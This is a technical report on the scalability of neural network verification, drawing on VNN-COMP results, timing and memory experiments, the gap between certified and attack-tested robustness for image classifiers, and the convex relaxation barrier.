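SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry, solved 1,551 instances, or 46%, which gives a sense of how hard the instances were. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University, one of the organisers, built it as a baseline for the other tools. It first attacks the network to look for a counterexample. If the attack fails, it runs CROWN, and then CROWN again with optimised slopes. It never splits a problem into cases, and it ran on a machine without a graphics processor.

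| Tool | Counterexamples | Proofs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,182 | 1,982 | 3,164 |
| SuperSimple | 1,007 | 544 | 1,551 |

SuperSimple found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs. Counterexamples are a poor guide to how verification scales, because an attack only has to run the network and adjust the input, and this is possible even on very large models. Proofs become computationally demanding as networks grow, but the headline solve rate counts proofs and counterexamples together.

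Benchmarks with many instances also count most toward the total, and these tend to have small networks. Almost a third of the regular track, 1,080 instances, comes from safeNLP, a benchmark of sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters. α,β-CROWN solved all of them and SuperSimple solved 823. Without safeNLP, α,β-CROWN's rate falls slightly, to 91%, but SuperSimple's falls to 32%. VGG16 accounts for about 0.5% of the instances, so a tool could fail all of them and its total would barely change.

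Filtering, by contrast, lowers some of the rates. The CIFAR-100 benchmark leaves out pictures that plain CROWN could prove robust, and keeps a small share with known counterexamples to help catch unsound tools. As a result, SuperSimple proved nothing but found 33 counterexamples, as many as the winner. If the benchmark had used every picture in the test set, both tools would probably have produced a larger share of proofs. The 80% that α,β-CROWN solved is therefore a rate for difficult pictures and can't be compared directly with the 100% for VGG16.

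Even the number of proofs can be unreliable. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) scored the 2025 entries under two rules, a strict one and a tolerant one that accepted counterexamples that missed the exact condition by a tiny margin. SobolBox, the sampling tool, received credit for 1,122 proofs under the strict rule and 740 under the tolerant one. Its wrong answers rose from 55 to 437 because more of the other tools' counterexamples counted against it under the tolerant rule.

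### Why the yearly totals don't form a trend

α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 regular-track instances in 2025 and 3,164 in 2026. It would be wrong to read this as a 23% improvement, because the regular track grew from 16 benchmarks to 24.

A benchmark qualifies for the regular track if at least half of the teams that enter tools vote for it, and other benchmarks go into a separate extended track. VGG16 moved from the extended track in 2025 to the regular track in 2026. Entrants can also propose benchmarks, and the α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24 in the 2026 regular track, one of them with outside collaborators. The same researchers therefore influence both the tests and the results. This needn't be unfair, since the team made some of its benchmarks harder by removing instances that its own basic method could solve.

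Scores are no better for tracking progress. The organisers score each tool on a benchmark as a percentage of the best tool's points, so the best tool always gets 100. For example, α,β-CROWN received 100 on the 2026 Challenging Certified Training benchmark after solving 38 of its 60 instances. Its maximum total of 1,600 under the tolerant rule in 2025 means only that no other tool beat it on any of the 16 benchmarks.

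Benchmarks can change while keeping the same name. The CIFAR-100 benchmark had four networks in 2022, and its proposers later kept only two to reduce its complexity. Other proposers simplified a network before entering it. For example, the object-detection benchmark replaces the main part of the YOLOv2 detector with a much smaller network. Such changes keep the instances solvable by current tools, so the solve rate can stay high regardless of how well verification scales to larger networks.

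Tool tuning adds to the problem. Teams have to fix their settings before the organisers publish the final test instances, so they can't tune on those instances. But they can still choose settings for each benchmark, and a network like VGG16 has been available to them for years. NNV's developers at Vanderbilt University say they tailor the verifier's approach to each benchmark. NeuralSAT, whose developers say it needs no tuning, solved 2,637 instances in 2026, about 500 fewer than the winner. Tuning can't explain that whole gap, since the tools also use different methods, but a new user with an unfamiliar network should expect results below the winner's.

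Progress is clearest on the ACAS Xu benchmark, which has hardly changed and still uses the ten properties from the original 2017 study. Its networks give turning advice to aircraft. In 2017, verification took anywhere from seconds to days, and some instances never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 instances with a limit of 116 seconds per instance, and α,β-CROWN needed only about two seconds for many of them. Verifiers have become far faster on these 300-neuron networks, but this is only weak evidence of how much larger a network they could now handle.

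The organisers recognise that the competition lacks a consistent measure of progress. Kaulen and colleagues suggested adding scored benchmarks designed to track progress from year to year, reducing tool tuning, and checking more strictly for unsound answers. Ladner and colleagues repeat all three suggestions in the 2026 report as ideas for future competitions.

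## Controlled measurements of running time and memory

A controlled experiment changes one factor and keeps the others fixed, so a rise in running time or memory has fewer possible causes than in the competition record. Few such experiments exist, and they cover small ranges of network size.

### Wider networks

Challenging Certified Training, a competition benchmark that Konstantin Kaulen proposed in 2026, is the closest thing to a controlled test of width. It contains six image classifiers built on CNN-7, a seven-layer convolutional network. The benchmark has three settings across two datasets, each with its own perturbation radius, and includes a standard and a wider version of the network for each setting. Kaulen trained all six networks with MTL-IBP, a form of certified training whose loss combines IBP bounds with the results of an attack. He ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network,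 with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

| Dataset and radius | Network | Correctly classified | Proved robust | Counterexample found | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 10.92% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 10.76% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 20.36% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 21.82% | 1.32% |
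| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 11.04% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 9.53% | 4.01% |

Ladner and colleagues report every column except the counterexamples, which is the number of correctly classified pictures minus those the verifier proved robust and those that timed out. This subtraction assumes that misclassified pictures never time out, which is reasonable because a misclassified picture is its own counterexample.

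At 2/255, widening the network more than doubled the timeouts. The share of images proved robust fell by almost six percentage points, but the share with counterexamples hardly changed. The verifier therefore proved fewer images robust because it ran out of time, and the wider network may be no less robust than the standard one. If both networks were robust on every image that timed out, the wide network would be robust on 74.6% of images and the standard one on 72.6%.

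At 8/255, widening made no difference to the timeouts. Ladner and colleagues don't explain this, but part of the reason is that fewer pictures need a long search. The standard network misclassifies 43% of the pictures, and another 20% have counterexamples, which an attack can often find quickly. The verifier had to prove or give up on the remaining 37%, compared with 73% at 2/255. Timeouts were also rarer among these remaining pictures. At 8/255, 3.6% of them timed out before widening and 3.7% after, compared with 9.1% and 19% at 2/255.

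Training probably explains the rest. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) searched for the settings that give the best trade-offs between ordinary and certified accuracy. Networks trained on IBP bounds without attacks were among the best at 8/255, but all the best networks at 2/255 came from methods that also use attacks. A network that does well at the larger radius therefore seems to need tight IBP bounds, which leave few neurons unstable. Widening such a network would mostly add stable neurons, which need no splitting. At 2/255, training can leave more neurons unstable, and a wider network has more of them. Counts of unstable neurons in the six networks would test this explanation, but the benchmark report doesn't include them.

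Relusplitter, another 2026 competition benchmark, uses a program that rewrites a network to have more unstable neurons while computing exactly the same function. This makes the same property harder to verify.

The networks in the width comparison may differ in more than width. At 2/255, the wide network classifies more pictures correctly but has lower certified accuracy, and one would expect the same pattern if its training had put less weight on the IBP bounds. The benchmark also has only two widths per setting, and its description doesn't give the ratio between them, so the results can't provide a growth rate.

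The 2,994 properties that timed out, out of 60,000, took about 830 hours of computation, or five weeks. The competition used only 60 of the 60,000 properties, and 36 of those were slow ones. For each network, Kaulen drew three that had taken between 100 and 1,000 seconds and three that had timed out. This is why α,β-CROWN solved 63% of the competition's instances, although it had solved 95% of the full set.

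### Larger radii

The perturbation radius is easier to vary than width because the network can stay the same. In the Leiden University doctoral thesis *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, König (2025) varied the radius for 79 image classifiers, using 100 images for each. The experiments compared eight complete verifiers at nine radii from 0.004 to 0.04, with a limit of one hour per problem. The study took about 16 years of CPU time and one year of GPU time, spread over many machines.

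The effect of the radius depended on the verifier. On digit classifiers with ReLUs, α,β-CROWN solved 90% of the problems at a radius of 0.012 and 84% across all nine radii. Marabou solved 40% at 0.012 and 42% across all nine. Most of the other processor-based tools solved many more problems than Marabou at small radii, but Marabou solved at least as many as they did at large radii, possibly because it relies more on exact constraint solving and less on bounds that loosen as the radius grows.

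A toy network shows how a larger radius increases the work of verification. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) describes one with two inputs and two hidden layers of two ReLUs each. The first layer applies ReLUs to 2x₁ + x₂ and −3x₁ + 4x₂, giving h₁ and h₂. The second applies ReLUs to 4h₁ − 2h₂ and 2h₁ + h₂. With the input set centred on x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, IBP gives the following counts.

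| Radius | Unstable neurons according to IBP | Most cases after splitting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 8 |

At a radius of 0.2, the neuron that IBP marks as unstable is always off. Its true input lies between −7.6 and −0.4, but IBP's interval runs from −9.2 to 1.2. A larger radius can therefore add cases in two ways, by making neurons truly unstable and by loosening the bounds until stable neurons look unstable. At a radius of 2, Marzari and colleagues found that the output lies between −33 and 18.9, while IBP gives −56 to 32.

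Running time doesn't keep rising with the radius, however, because counterexamples also become more common and easier to find. When König raised the radius about 17-fold, from 0.012 to 0.2, for VeriNet, another of the eight verifiers, the number of unsolved problems rose by about half, from 701 to 1,066 out of 2,500. A verifier tends to take longest near the radius at which the property stops being true, where proofs need tight bounds and attacks have few counterexamples to find. A fair comparison between network sizes has to allow for this, since the same radius may be far below that point for one network and close to it for another.

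König's networks also vary in depth, and include digit classifiers with two, four and six layers of 256 neurons. But the thesis groups its results by dataset and type of nonlinear function, so the results don't show how running time grows with depth.

### Fitting a growth curve when some runs time out

Extrapolating from measurements requires fitting a curve to them. Two common candidates for running time t as a function of the number of neurons n are a power law, t = a·nᵇ, and an exponential, t = a·cⁿ. Each doubling of n multiplies the time by 2ᵇ under a power law, while each additional neuron multiplies it by c under an exponential.

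Plotting the data on logarithmic axes helps to distinguish the power law from the exponential. Taking logarithms of the power law gives log t = log a + b·log n, which is a straight line with slope b when both axes are logarithmic (a log-log plot). The exponential gives log t = log a + n·log c, which is a straight line when only the time axis is logarithmic and curves upwards on a log-log plot.

Timeouts make the fit harder. If a verifier stops at a 100-second limit, we know only that the true running time exceeds 100 seconds. Statisticians call this a censored observation. Leaving out the timeouts removes the slowest runs, and entering them as 100 seconds understates their running times. Both mistakes make running time appear to grow more slowly with network size than it does, because larger networks have more timeouts.

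A better estimate of the mean running time needs an assumption about how long the timed-out runs would have taken. The simplest assumption is that an unfinished run has the same chance of finishing in each further second. The best estimate of the mean is then the total time spent on all runs, including those that timed out, divided by the number of runs that finished.

In an invented example, a researcher verifies 20 properties on each of three networks, with widths of 100, 200 and 400 neurons and a time limit of 100 seconds.

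| Width | Finished | Total time of finished runs | Timeouts | Mean without timeouts | Mean with timeouts as 100 s | Censored estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 200 s | 0 | 10 s | 10 s | 10 s |
| 200 | 18 | 520 s | 2 | 29 s | 36 s | 40 s |
| 400 | 9 | 340 s | 11 | 38 s | 72 s | 160 s |

For the widest network, the censored estimate is (340 + 11 × 100)/9 = 160 seconds. The censored estimates quadruple each time the width doubles, so they follow a power law with an exponent of 2. The other two methods give exponents of about 1.0 and 1.4 between the smallest and the largest width. For a network 10,000 neurons wide, the same 60 runs give a predicted mean of 14 minutes if the timeouts are left out, two hours if they are entered as 100 seconds, and 28 hours if the censored estimate is used.

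The choice of curve can matter far more. With only the first two widths, a power law and an exponential both fit perfectly, since either can pass through any two points. Under the exponential, the time quadruples for every 100 extra neurons. At a width of 10,000, it predicts about 4 × 10⁶⁰ seconds, while the power law predicts 28 hours. The third width is enough to distinguish them in this example. There, the exponential predicts a mean of 640 seconds and about 17 timeouts out of 20, while the power law predicts 160 seconds and 11 timeouts, as in the table. A real experiment would need more than three widths and many more properties to distinguish the curves reliably.

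Timeouts can strongly affect an average, as they do in König's results. On the digit classifiers with ReLUs, VeriNet's average time was 263 seconds over the 1,913 problems that at least one of the processor-based verifiers solved. VeriNet failed on 114 of these, and König counted each failure as 3,600 seconds. The failures contribute about 215 of the 263 seconds, while the problems that VeriNet solved took about 52 seconds on average. The average also leaves out the 587 problems that none of the five processor-based verifiers solved, which probably include the hardest.

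The same figures show that the constant-chance assumption can fail badly. Under it, VeriNet's mean running time would be 280 seconds, and almost no run would last an hour. But VeriNet failed on 114 problems, and nearly all its failures on these networks were timeouts. Many problems finish quickly, while a minority take extremely long. A fit should therefore use a distribution with a long tail, such as the log-normal, or use the median instead of the mean. The median can be measured as long as fewer than half of the runs time out, but it doesn't show how long the hardest properties take.

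Kaulen and colleagues measured how much of the computation goes into this tail. For MTL-IBP networks on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, lowering the time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds cut total verification time from 1,311 to 208 hours, so about 84% of the time had been spent continuing runs past their first 100 seconds. The same networks had the best trade-offs between ordinary and certified accuracy under both limits, so they recommend against ever-longer time limits for comparing training methods. The long runs are still useful for extrapolation because they show how long the slowest proofs take.

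Running out of memory also hides the true running time. With 3 GB of memory, the verifier nnenum ran out on 746 of König's 2,500 digit problems. With 30 GB it never ran out, but 667 problems timed out instead, so nnenum solved only 79 more problems with ten times the memory. Counting only memory failures would have made memory look like the main obstacle, when most of these problems also needed more than an hour.

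### Verifiers that model rounding

All the running times so far come from verifiers that ignore rounding. A proof about the deployed program has to account for every rounding step, which makes verification much harder.

Rounding can change a function's properties. In exact arithmetic, the SoftSign function, x/(1 + |x|), always gives a larger output for a larger input. In 32-bit arithmetic, an input of 15 gives 0.9375, but an input of about 15.000003 gives about 0.9374999. A correct proof that the mathematical function never decreases would therefore be wrong for the program.

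Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, tested eight verifiers that were designed for ordinary C programs and can model rounding exactly. The 912 test problems range from single functions to whole networks with up to 170,000 parameters. Some problems form series that vary mainly in network size. For example, 16 networks approximate the same polynomial with one to four hidden layers and between 4 and 1,024 neurons per layer. Each verifier had 15 GB of memory and 900 seconds of processor time per problem.

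On average, the verifiers gave a correct answer on 11% of the problems and a wrong one on 3%. They couldn't reliably check more than one layer at a time, and the benchmark's single-layer problems use layers with only two to ten values. Some failures occurred because the tools don't fully support the standard mathematical functions that many networks use, not because of size. But the results barely improved when Manino and colleagues supplied explicit versions of these functions.

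Verifiers that assume exact numbers usually settle a property more easily when it is clearly true or clearly false. Manino and colleagues also found that this pattern didn't hold for the software verifiers, so weakening a specification may not make it easier for them to prove.

Rounding may nevertheless have little effect on verdicts in many cases. Manino and colleagues translated two sets of competition problems into C programs and rechecked the known counterexamples. For 206 of the 208 false properties, at least one counterexample still worked. This result doesn't provide the same reassurance about proofs, because checking a counterexample takes one run of the program, while confirming a proof would require verifying the program for every input in the set.

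### Splitting one bounding pass between two processors

Memory is easier to measure than running time, because a single bounding pass uses nearly the same amount whatever the verdict. Vorobyov and Ilyushin measured memory use on one and two graphics processors with 48 GB each. They took two methods that companies use to train large models and adapted them to auto_LiRPA, the library that computes bounds inside α,β-CROWN.

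Tensor parallelism splits both the weights and CROWN's coefficient matrices across processors, so each processor does part of every calculation. On Vorobyov and Ilyushin's billion-weight network, using two processors instead of one reduced peak memory per processor from 26.8 GB to 13.5 GB.

But this method can loosen the bounds, because it uses IBP instead of CROWN for ReLUs inside a split block. CROWN would require the processors to exchange data at every step. The table shows how much the final bounds changed on digit classifiers with 256 neurons per layer.

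| Network | Split blocks | Shift in lower bound | Shift in upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition network, 2 layers | 1 | 0.00000006 | 0.00000006 |
| Vorobyov and Ilyushin's own, 4 layers | 2 | 2.51 | 2.49 |
| Competition network, 4 layers | 2 | 5.64 | 3.98 |
| Competition network, 6 layers | 3 | 792 | 750 |

All these bounds are sound, but proving local robustness requires a lower bound above zero, and one that drops by 792 will almost certainly fall below it. The billion-weight network didn't have this problem because it had only one hidden layer, so its result doesn't apply to a deep network of the same size.

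The other method, fully sharded data parallelism, splits only the storage of the weights. Before computing a layer, each processor collects the rest of that layer's weights from the other processor, then deletes them afterwards. Both processors still perform the whole calculation with the same operations in the same order. The bounds were identical to the last bit in all eight tests, but the savings were smaller.

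| Width | Layers | Peak memory, one processor | Peak memory, each of two | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 4 | 3.8 GB | 2.5 GB | 34% |
| 8,192 | 4 | 14.8 GB | 9.8 GB | 34% |
| 4,096 | 8 | 16.7 GB | 10.2 GB | 39% |

On networks up to 1,024 neurons wide, the overhead of exchanging weights cancelled out the saving. On wider networks, the saving is limited because every processor still holds the full coefficient matrices and one complete layer of weights, and adding processors can't reduce the memory these take up. Vorobyov and Ilyushin therefore expect each further processor to help less, although they didn't test more than two.

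In the one-processor column, doubling the width multiplied peak memory by 3.9, close to the factor of four that the formula for memory use predicts. Doubling the depth multiplied it by 4.4, although the formula predicts at most a factor of two. Most of the extra memory came from the software. At a width of 4,096, the weights take at most 0.27 GB for four layers and 0.54 GB for eight, but the program occupied 2.3 GB and 9.7 GB before computing any bounds. Vorobyov and Ilyushin attribute the difference partly to buffers that auto_LiRPA creates while it builds its representation of the network.

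This makes extrapolation with depth very uncertain. A power law through the two measured depths has an exponent of 2.1 and predicts about 3.7 TB for 100 layers at a width of 4,096. The formula, with four coefficient matrices in memory at once, predicts only 7 GB, about 500 times less. A leaner program might achieve the lower figure, but this one might need the higher if its overhead kept growing at the same rate. An exponential through the same two points would predict around 10¹⁶ GB, but the formula rules this out for CROWN itself because it shows that memory grows only in proportion to depth. No such formula rules out exponential growth in the running time of branch and bound.

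### Memory during branch and bound

A complete verifier uses memory differently because it bounds many cases at once. α,β-CROWN optimises the slope α of the line that bounds each unstable ReLU from below, and stores separate slopes for each case and each quantity it bounds. On a six-layer digit classifier, the weights took about 1.5 MB and the slopes about 1.5 GB.

On this network, processing 512 cases at once took 212 MB of memory, and processing 4,096 took 1,537 MB. A straight line through these two points gives a fixed requirement of about 22 MB plus 0.37 MB per case, so four extra cases need about as much memory as all the weights. Splitting the weights between two processors therefore couldn't save much memory, and exchanging them added about 4 MB to the peak.

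Larger and more complex networks gave the same result:

- A convolutional classifier for CIFAR-100 had 95 MB of weights and more than 4 GB of slopes. Its peak was 4.61 GB on one processor and 4.64 GB on each of two. The verifier proved the property before making any split, so the slopes can fill memory even with a single case.
- One of the competition's small vision transformers had 0.3 MB of weights but needed 1,020 MB, about 3,400 times as much. Vorobyov and Ilyushin had to fix three incompatibilities in the library before it would run at all with split weights.

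Vorobyov and Ilyushin found that splitting the weights appeared to give a 27-fold advantage in early runs because the one-processor version automatically enlarged its batches of cases and the two-processor version did not. The advantage disappeared after they forced both versions to process the same cases.

A verifier can save memory by processing fewer cases at a time, but it then needs more rounds. In ten rounds, the digit classifier's verifier covered 6,236 cases with the smaller batch and 49,888 with the larger one. A cluster could give each processor its own cases, since the cases don't depend on one another. This would speed up the search but wouldn't reduce the memory each case needs. If a case is too large for one processor's memory, its slopes have to be split as well. Vorobyov and Ilyushin propose this as the next step but haven't yet tested it.

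## The gap between attack-tested and certified robustness

Running time and memory show whether a verifier can finish on a network, but not how much it can prove about that network. Researchers usually measure that with the certification gap, which is attack-tested accuracy minus certified accuracy. For a given network, set of test images and perturbation radius, certified accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and a verifier proves robust. Attack-tested accuracy is the share that the network classifies correctly and on which a given attack finds no failure. The true robust accuracy lies between the two, because a sound verifier never proves a false property, and an attack can miss failures but can't report false ones.

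### Proved, broken and undecided images

In a hypothetical example, a classifier gets 150 of 1,000 test images wrong. For another 150, an attack finds an input within the perturbation radius that the network misclassifies, so attack-tested accuracy is 70%. A verifier proves 400 images robust, so certified accuracy is 40%. The remaining 300 images are undecided and account for the 30-point gap between the two accuracies.

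The gap includes errors from both the verifier and the attack. Suppose 200 of the undecided images are robust but the verifier's bounds were too loose to prove it, while the other 100 have counterexamples that the attack missed. True robust accuracy is then 60%, which neither tool reports. A better verifier could prove that the 200 images are robust, and a better attack could find counterexamples for the other 100, but nobody knows in advance which images are in which group.

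More computation separates the two errors, at least in part:

| Run | Misclassified | Broken | Undecided | Proved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First attack and first verifier run | 150 | 150 | 300 | 400 | 30 points |
| Stronger attack | 150 | 210 | 240 | 400 | 24 points |
| Stronger attack and longer verifier run | 150 | 210 | 120 | 520 | 12 points |

Of the original 30 points, at least 12 came from loose bounds and at least 6 from a weak attack. The other 12 could have come from either. A complete verifier with unlimited time would close the gap by determining whether each image is robust.

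Published results allow a rough version of this calculation. Kaulen and colleagues list two certified accuracies for a CIFAR-10 network that other researchers trained with MTL-IBP at a radius of 2/255: 51.35% with CROWN alone and 63.24% with a complete verifier. Kaulen and colleagues also trained a close copy of the network, which had an attack-tested accuracy of 68.76%. If the original network has the same attack-tested accuracy, the complete verifier reduced its gap from about 17 points to 5.5, so loose bounds caused at least two thirds of the 17-point gap.

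At 8/255, by contrast, the complete verifier raised certified accuracy only from 34.64% to 35.44%, while the copy's attack-tested accuracy was 38.06%. Most of this smaller gap probably arose because the attack missed counterexamples. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) measured a gap of only 0.6 points on another MTL-IBP network at 8/255, using an ordinary attack combined with a branch-and-bound search, which can find counterexamples that ordinary attacks miss.

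All this assumes that the attack and the verifier test exactly the same property. If counterexamples only have to meet the condition within a small tolerance, the same image can count as both proved robust and successfully attacked, as Ladner and colleagues point out. Certified accuracy could then exceed attack-tested accuracy. Under the competition's 2026 rules, a counterexample can overturn a proof only if it meets the specification without any tolerance.

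### Training, radius and size

Training affects the gap more than any other factor researchers have measured. Mao and colleagues used several methods to train CNN-7 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes. The table shows three of these methods. EDAC is a strong form of adversarial training. Ordinary accuracy is the share of unaltered images the network classifies correctly.

| Radius | Training | Ordinary accuracy | Attack-tested accuracy | Certified accuracy | Gap in points |
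|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | EDAC | 89.18% | 72.42% | about 0% | about 72 |
| 2/255 | IBP | 67.49% | 56.10% | 55.99% | 0.11 |
| 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 67.69% | 64.41% | 3.28 |
| 8/255 | EDAC | 78.95% | 42.48% | about 0% | about 42 |
| 8/255 | IBP | 48.51% | 35.48% | 35.28% | 0.20 |
| 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 54.28% | 36.02% | 35.41% | 0.61 |

The zeros for EDAC come from only the first ten test images. Mao and colleagues gave the verifier 1,000 seconds for each, and it proved none of them robust. A verifier that could prove 26% of all images robust would still fail on all ten images in a random sample about 5% of the time. The results are therefore consistent with a gap as small as 46 points at 2/255, which is still 14 times the gap for MTL-IBP.

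With MTL-IBP, the gap is smaller at the larger radius. Mao and colleagues trained a separate network for each radius, so this doesn't mean that a larger radius makes verification easier. At 8/255, training has to keep the bounds tight over a much larger input set, and the resulting network loses about 25 points of ordinary accuracy.

For a fixed network, the gap widens and then narrows as the radius grows. At a radius of zero, ordinary, attack-tested and certified accuracy are equal. At a very large radius, attacks break nearly every image, so almost none are left to certify. In between, certified accuracy can fall very quickly. *Veriphi* (Deshmukh, Savin and Arya, 2026) tested a small CIFAR-10 network with ordinary training and verified 82% of 512 images at a radius of 0.001, 13% at 0.004 and 1% at 0.006 (about 1.5/255). It doesn't report attack-tested accuracy at these radii, so the results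 show how quickly certified accuracy falls but not the size of the gap. The study also concludes that IBP training fails on CIFAR-10, but Mao and colleagues' 55.99% contradicts this, so the failure probably reflects the particular network or training settings.

A wider network can also have a larger gap. In Kaulen's comparison of standard and wide CNN-7 networks, where the gap is the share of images on which verification timed out, it was 6.6 points for the standard network and 14.3 for the wide one at 2/255. At 8/255, it was 1.3 points for both.

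The evidence on depth is less direct. In a preliminary test at 2/255, Kaulen and colleagues compared CNN-7 with versions that had five and nine layers. The wide seven-layer network gave most of the best trade-offs between ordinary and certified accuracy, and the other good ones they describe came from five-layer or standard seven-layer networks. This suggests that extra depth doesn't improve this trade-off under certified training. But they limited the verifier to 300 seconds per image, which may favour smaller networks, and they didn't report attack-tested accuracy for each depth.

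### The best attack-tested and the best certified networks

The difference between the highest reported attack-tested accuracy and the highest reported certified accuracy doesn't measure how loose a verifier is, because the two records belong to different networks. People often confuse this difference with the certification gap.

The attack-tested records come from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, found that the top CIFAR-10 model at 8/255 had an attack-tested accuracy of 75.28% in July 2026. The best certified accuracy at that radius from IBP-based training is 35.49%, from the standard CNN-7 network in Kaulen's width comparison. The difference is 39.8 points, which splits into three parts:

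- About 32.8 points separate the 75.28% record from the 42.48% that Mao and colleagues reached on CNN-7 with adversarial training. The record model has a far larger architecture, and its developers used more advanced methods.
- About 5.7 points separate that 42.48% from the 36.8% of images on which the certified network was either proved robust or left undecided. This is roughly the robustness that CNN-7 loses when researchers train it for certification.
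- The last 1.3 points are the certified network's own certification gap.

Loose bounds on the certified network therefore account directly for only 1.3 of the 39.8 points. They account indirectly for much more, because verifiers can't prove robustness for the 75.28% model and researchers have to train a separate, weaker network to get certificates.

RobustBench has no ranking at 2/255, but the record model at 8/255 gives a rough range. Images that this model classifies correctly under AutoAttack at 8/255 should also be classified correctly at 2/255, and its attack-tested accuracy can't exceed its ordinary accuracy of 93.6%, so its score at 2/255 should lie between about 75% and 94%. The best certified accuracy at 2/255 is 66.04%, again from Kaulen's standard CNN-7, which puts the difference between the two kinds of network between 9 and 28 points.

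On ImageNet, which contains photographs in 1,000 classes, Bunzel gives a top attack-tested accuracy of 62.12% at a radius of 4/255. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports a certified accuracy of 41.2% at 36/255 for a two-billion-parameter 1-Lipschitz network. Subtracting one figure from the other would be meaningless because the two radii measure distance differently. RobustBench's radius limits the change to each colour value separately, while *LipNeXt*'s limits the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of all squared changes. In a picture with 150,528 colour values, changing each one by 4/255 gives an ℓ2 distance of about 6.1, or 43 times *LipNeXt*'s radius. Spread evenly over the picture, *LipNeXt*'s radius allows less than a tenth of one brightness step per value.

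| Images | Best attack-tested accuracy | Ordinary accuracy of that model | Best certified accuracy | Ordinary accuracy of that model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 35.49% | 57.19% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 75% to 94% (inferred) | 93.6% | 66.04% | 83.54% |
| ImageNet | 62.12% (4/255 per value) | 78.80% | 41.2% (36/255 in ℓ2) | 57.0% |

Both kinds of robustness reduce ordinary accuracy. Bunzel compared the attack-tested leaders with the best models trained without a defence, which reach 99.5% on CIFAR-10 and 91.0% on ImageNet. The attack-tested leaders score 5.9 points lower on CIFAR-10 and 12.2 points lower on ImageNet. The certified CIFAR-10 network at 8/255 scores 42 points lower than the best undefended model.

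The attack-tested records rose steadily until 2024. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) lists CIFAR-10 records at 8/255 of 70.69% and 71.07% from 2023, and reports a new record of 74%. The current record of 75.28% followed later in 2024. RobustBench has listed no newer model, though better ones may exist outside the leaderboard. On ImageNet, the largest model in *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) had a robust accuracy of 47.60%, nearly 15 points below today's leader.

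Certified accuracy has improved more at small radii than at larger ones. For IBP-based methods on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the best result rose from 54% in 2020 to 63% in 2023 and 66% in 2026. On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced, 200-class version of ImageNet, certified accuracy at 1/255 rose from 18% in 2021 to 31% in 2026. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it rose only from 34.97% in 2021 to 35.49% now. Kaulen and colleagues found that results for the same training settings varied by up to half a point between random seeds, so the whole increase at 8/255 could be chance.

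The record certified accuracies are probably somewhat higher than the same networks would achieve on new images, because researchers commonly choose training settings by checking results on the test set. When Kaulen and colleagues chose settings on separate images instead, the trade-offs between ordinary and certified accuracy got worse. Each individual proof remains valid.

### The convex relaxation barrier

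The networks that score best against attacks were not trained for verification, so verifiers would need tighter bounds to certify them. Better linear bounds on each ReLU can tighten the network's overall bounds only up to a limit, which Salman and colleagues described in 2019 and called the convex relaxation barrier.

A verifier that bounds a network in one pass replaces each unstable ReLU with a convex region, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. Maximizing a linear function over such a region is comparatively easy. The smallest convex region that contains the ReLU's graph is a triangle, bounded above by CROWN's upper line (y/2 + 1 when y lies between −2 and 2) and below by both 0 and y. CROWN uses only one lower line at a time, so its region is larger. The best method that treats neurons one at a time would use the full triangle for every ReLU and solve the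 resulting problem exactly. Salman and colleagues showed that many existing verifiers approximate this method, and that even the method itself left much of the gap between attack-tested and certified robustness on the networks they tested.

The two-input network from the first section shows why. Let h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with both inputs between −1 and 1. The sum h₁ + h₂ never exceeds 2. The two triangles give the following limits:

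- h₁ ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1
- h₂ ≤ (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1

Adding the two inequalities gives h₁ + h₂ ≤ x₁ + 2, which is at most 3. This bound is loose. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, each ReLU outputs 1, but its triangle allows 1.5. Each triangle is the smallest convex region that contains its ReLU's graph, so no other choice of lines can bring the limit below 3. The specification h₁ + h₂ ≤ 2.5 is true, but no verifier that relaxes the neurons separately can prove it in one pass.

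A multi-neuron constraint bounds several ReLUs together. Here h₁ + h₂ ≤ x₁ + 1 holds for every input. The two sides are equal at the four corners of the input square, and the left side cannot exceed the right between them because a sum of ReLUs is convex. This constraint gives a limit of 2, which is exact.

Branching also proves the limit of 2, but it takes three cases, while the joint constraint needs a single pass. If x₁ + x₂ is negative, h₁ is zero and the triangle for h₂ gives a limit of 2. If x₁ + x₂ is at least zero, the limit stays at 3 and the verifier has to split the second ReLU as well. The sum is then 2x₁ when both ReLUs are on and x₁ + x₂ when only the first is on, and neither exceeds 2.

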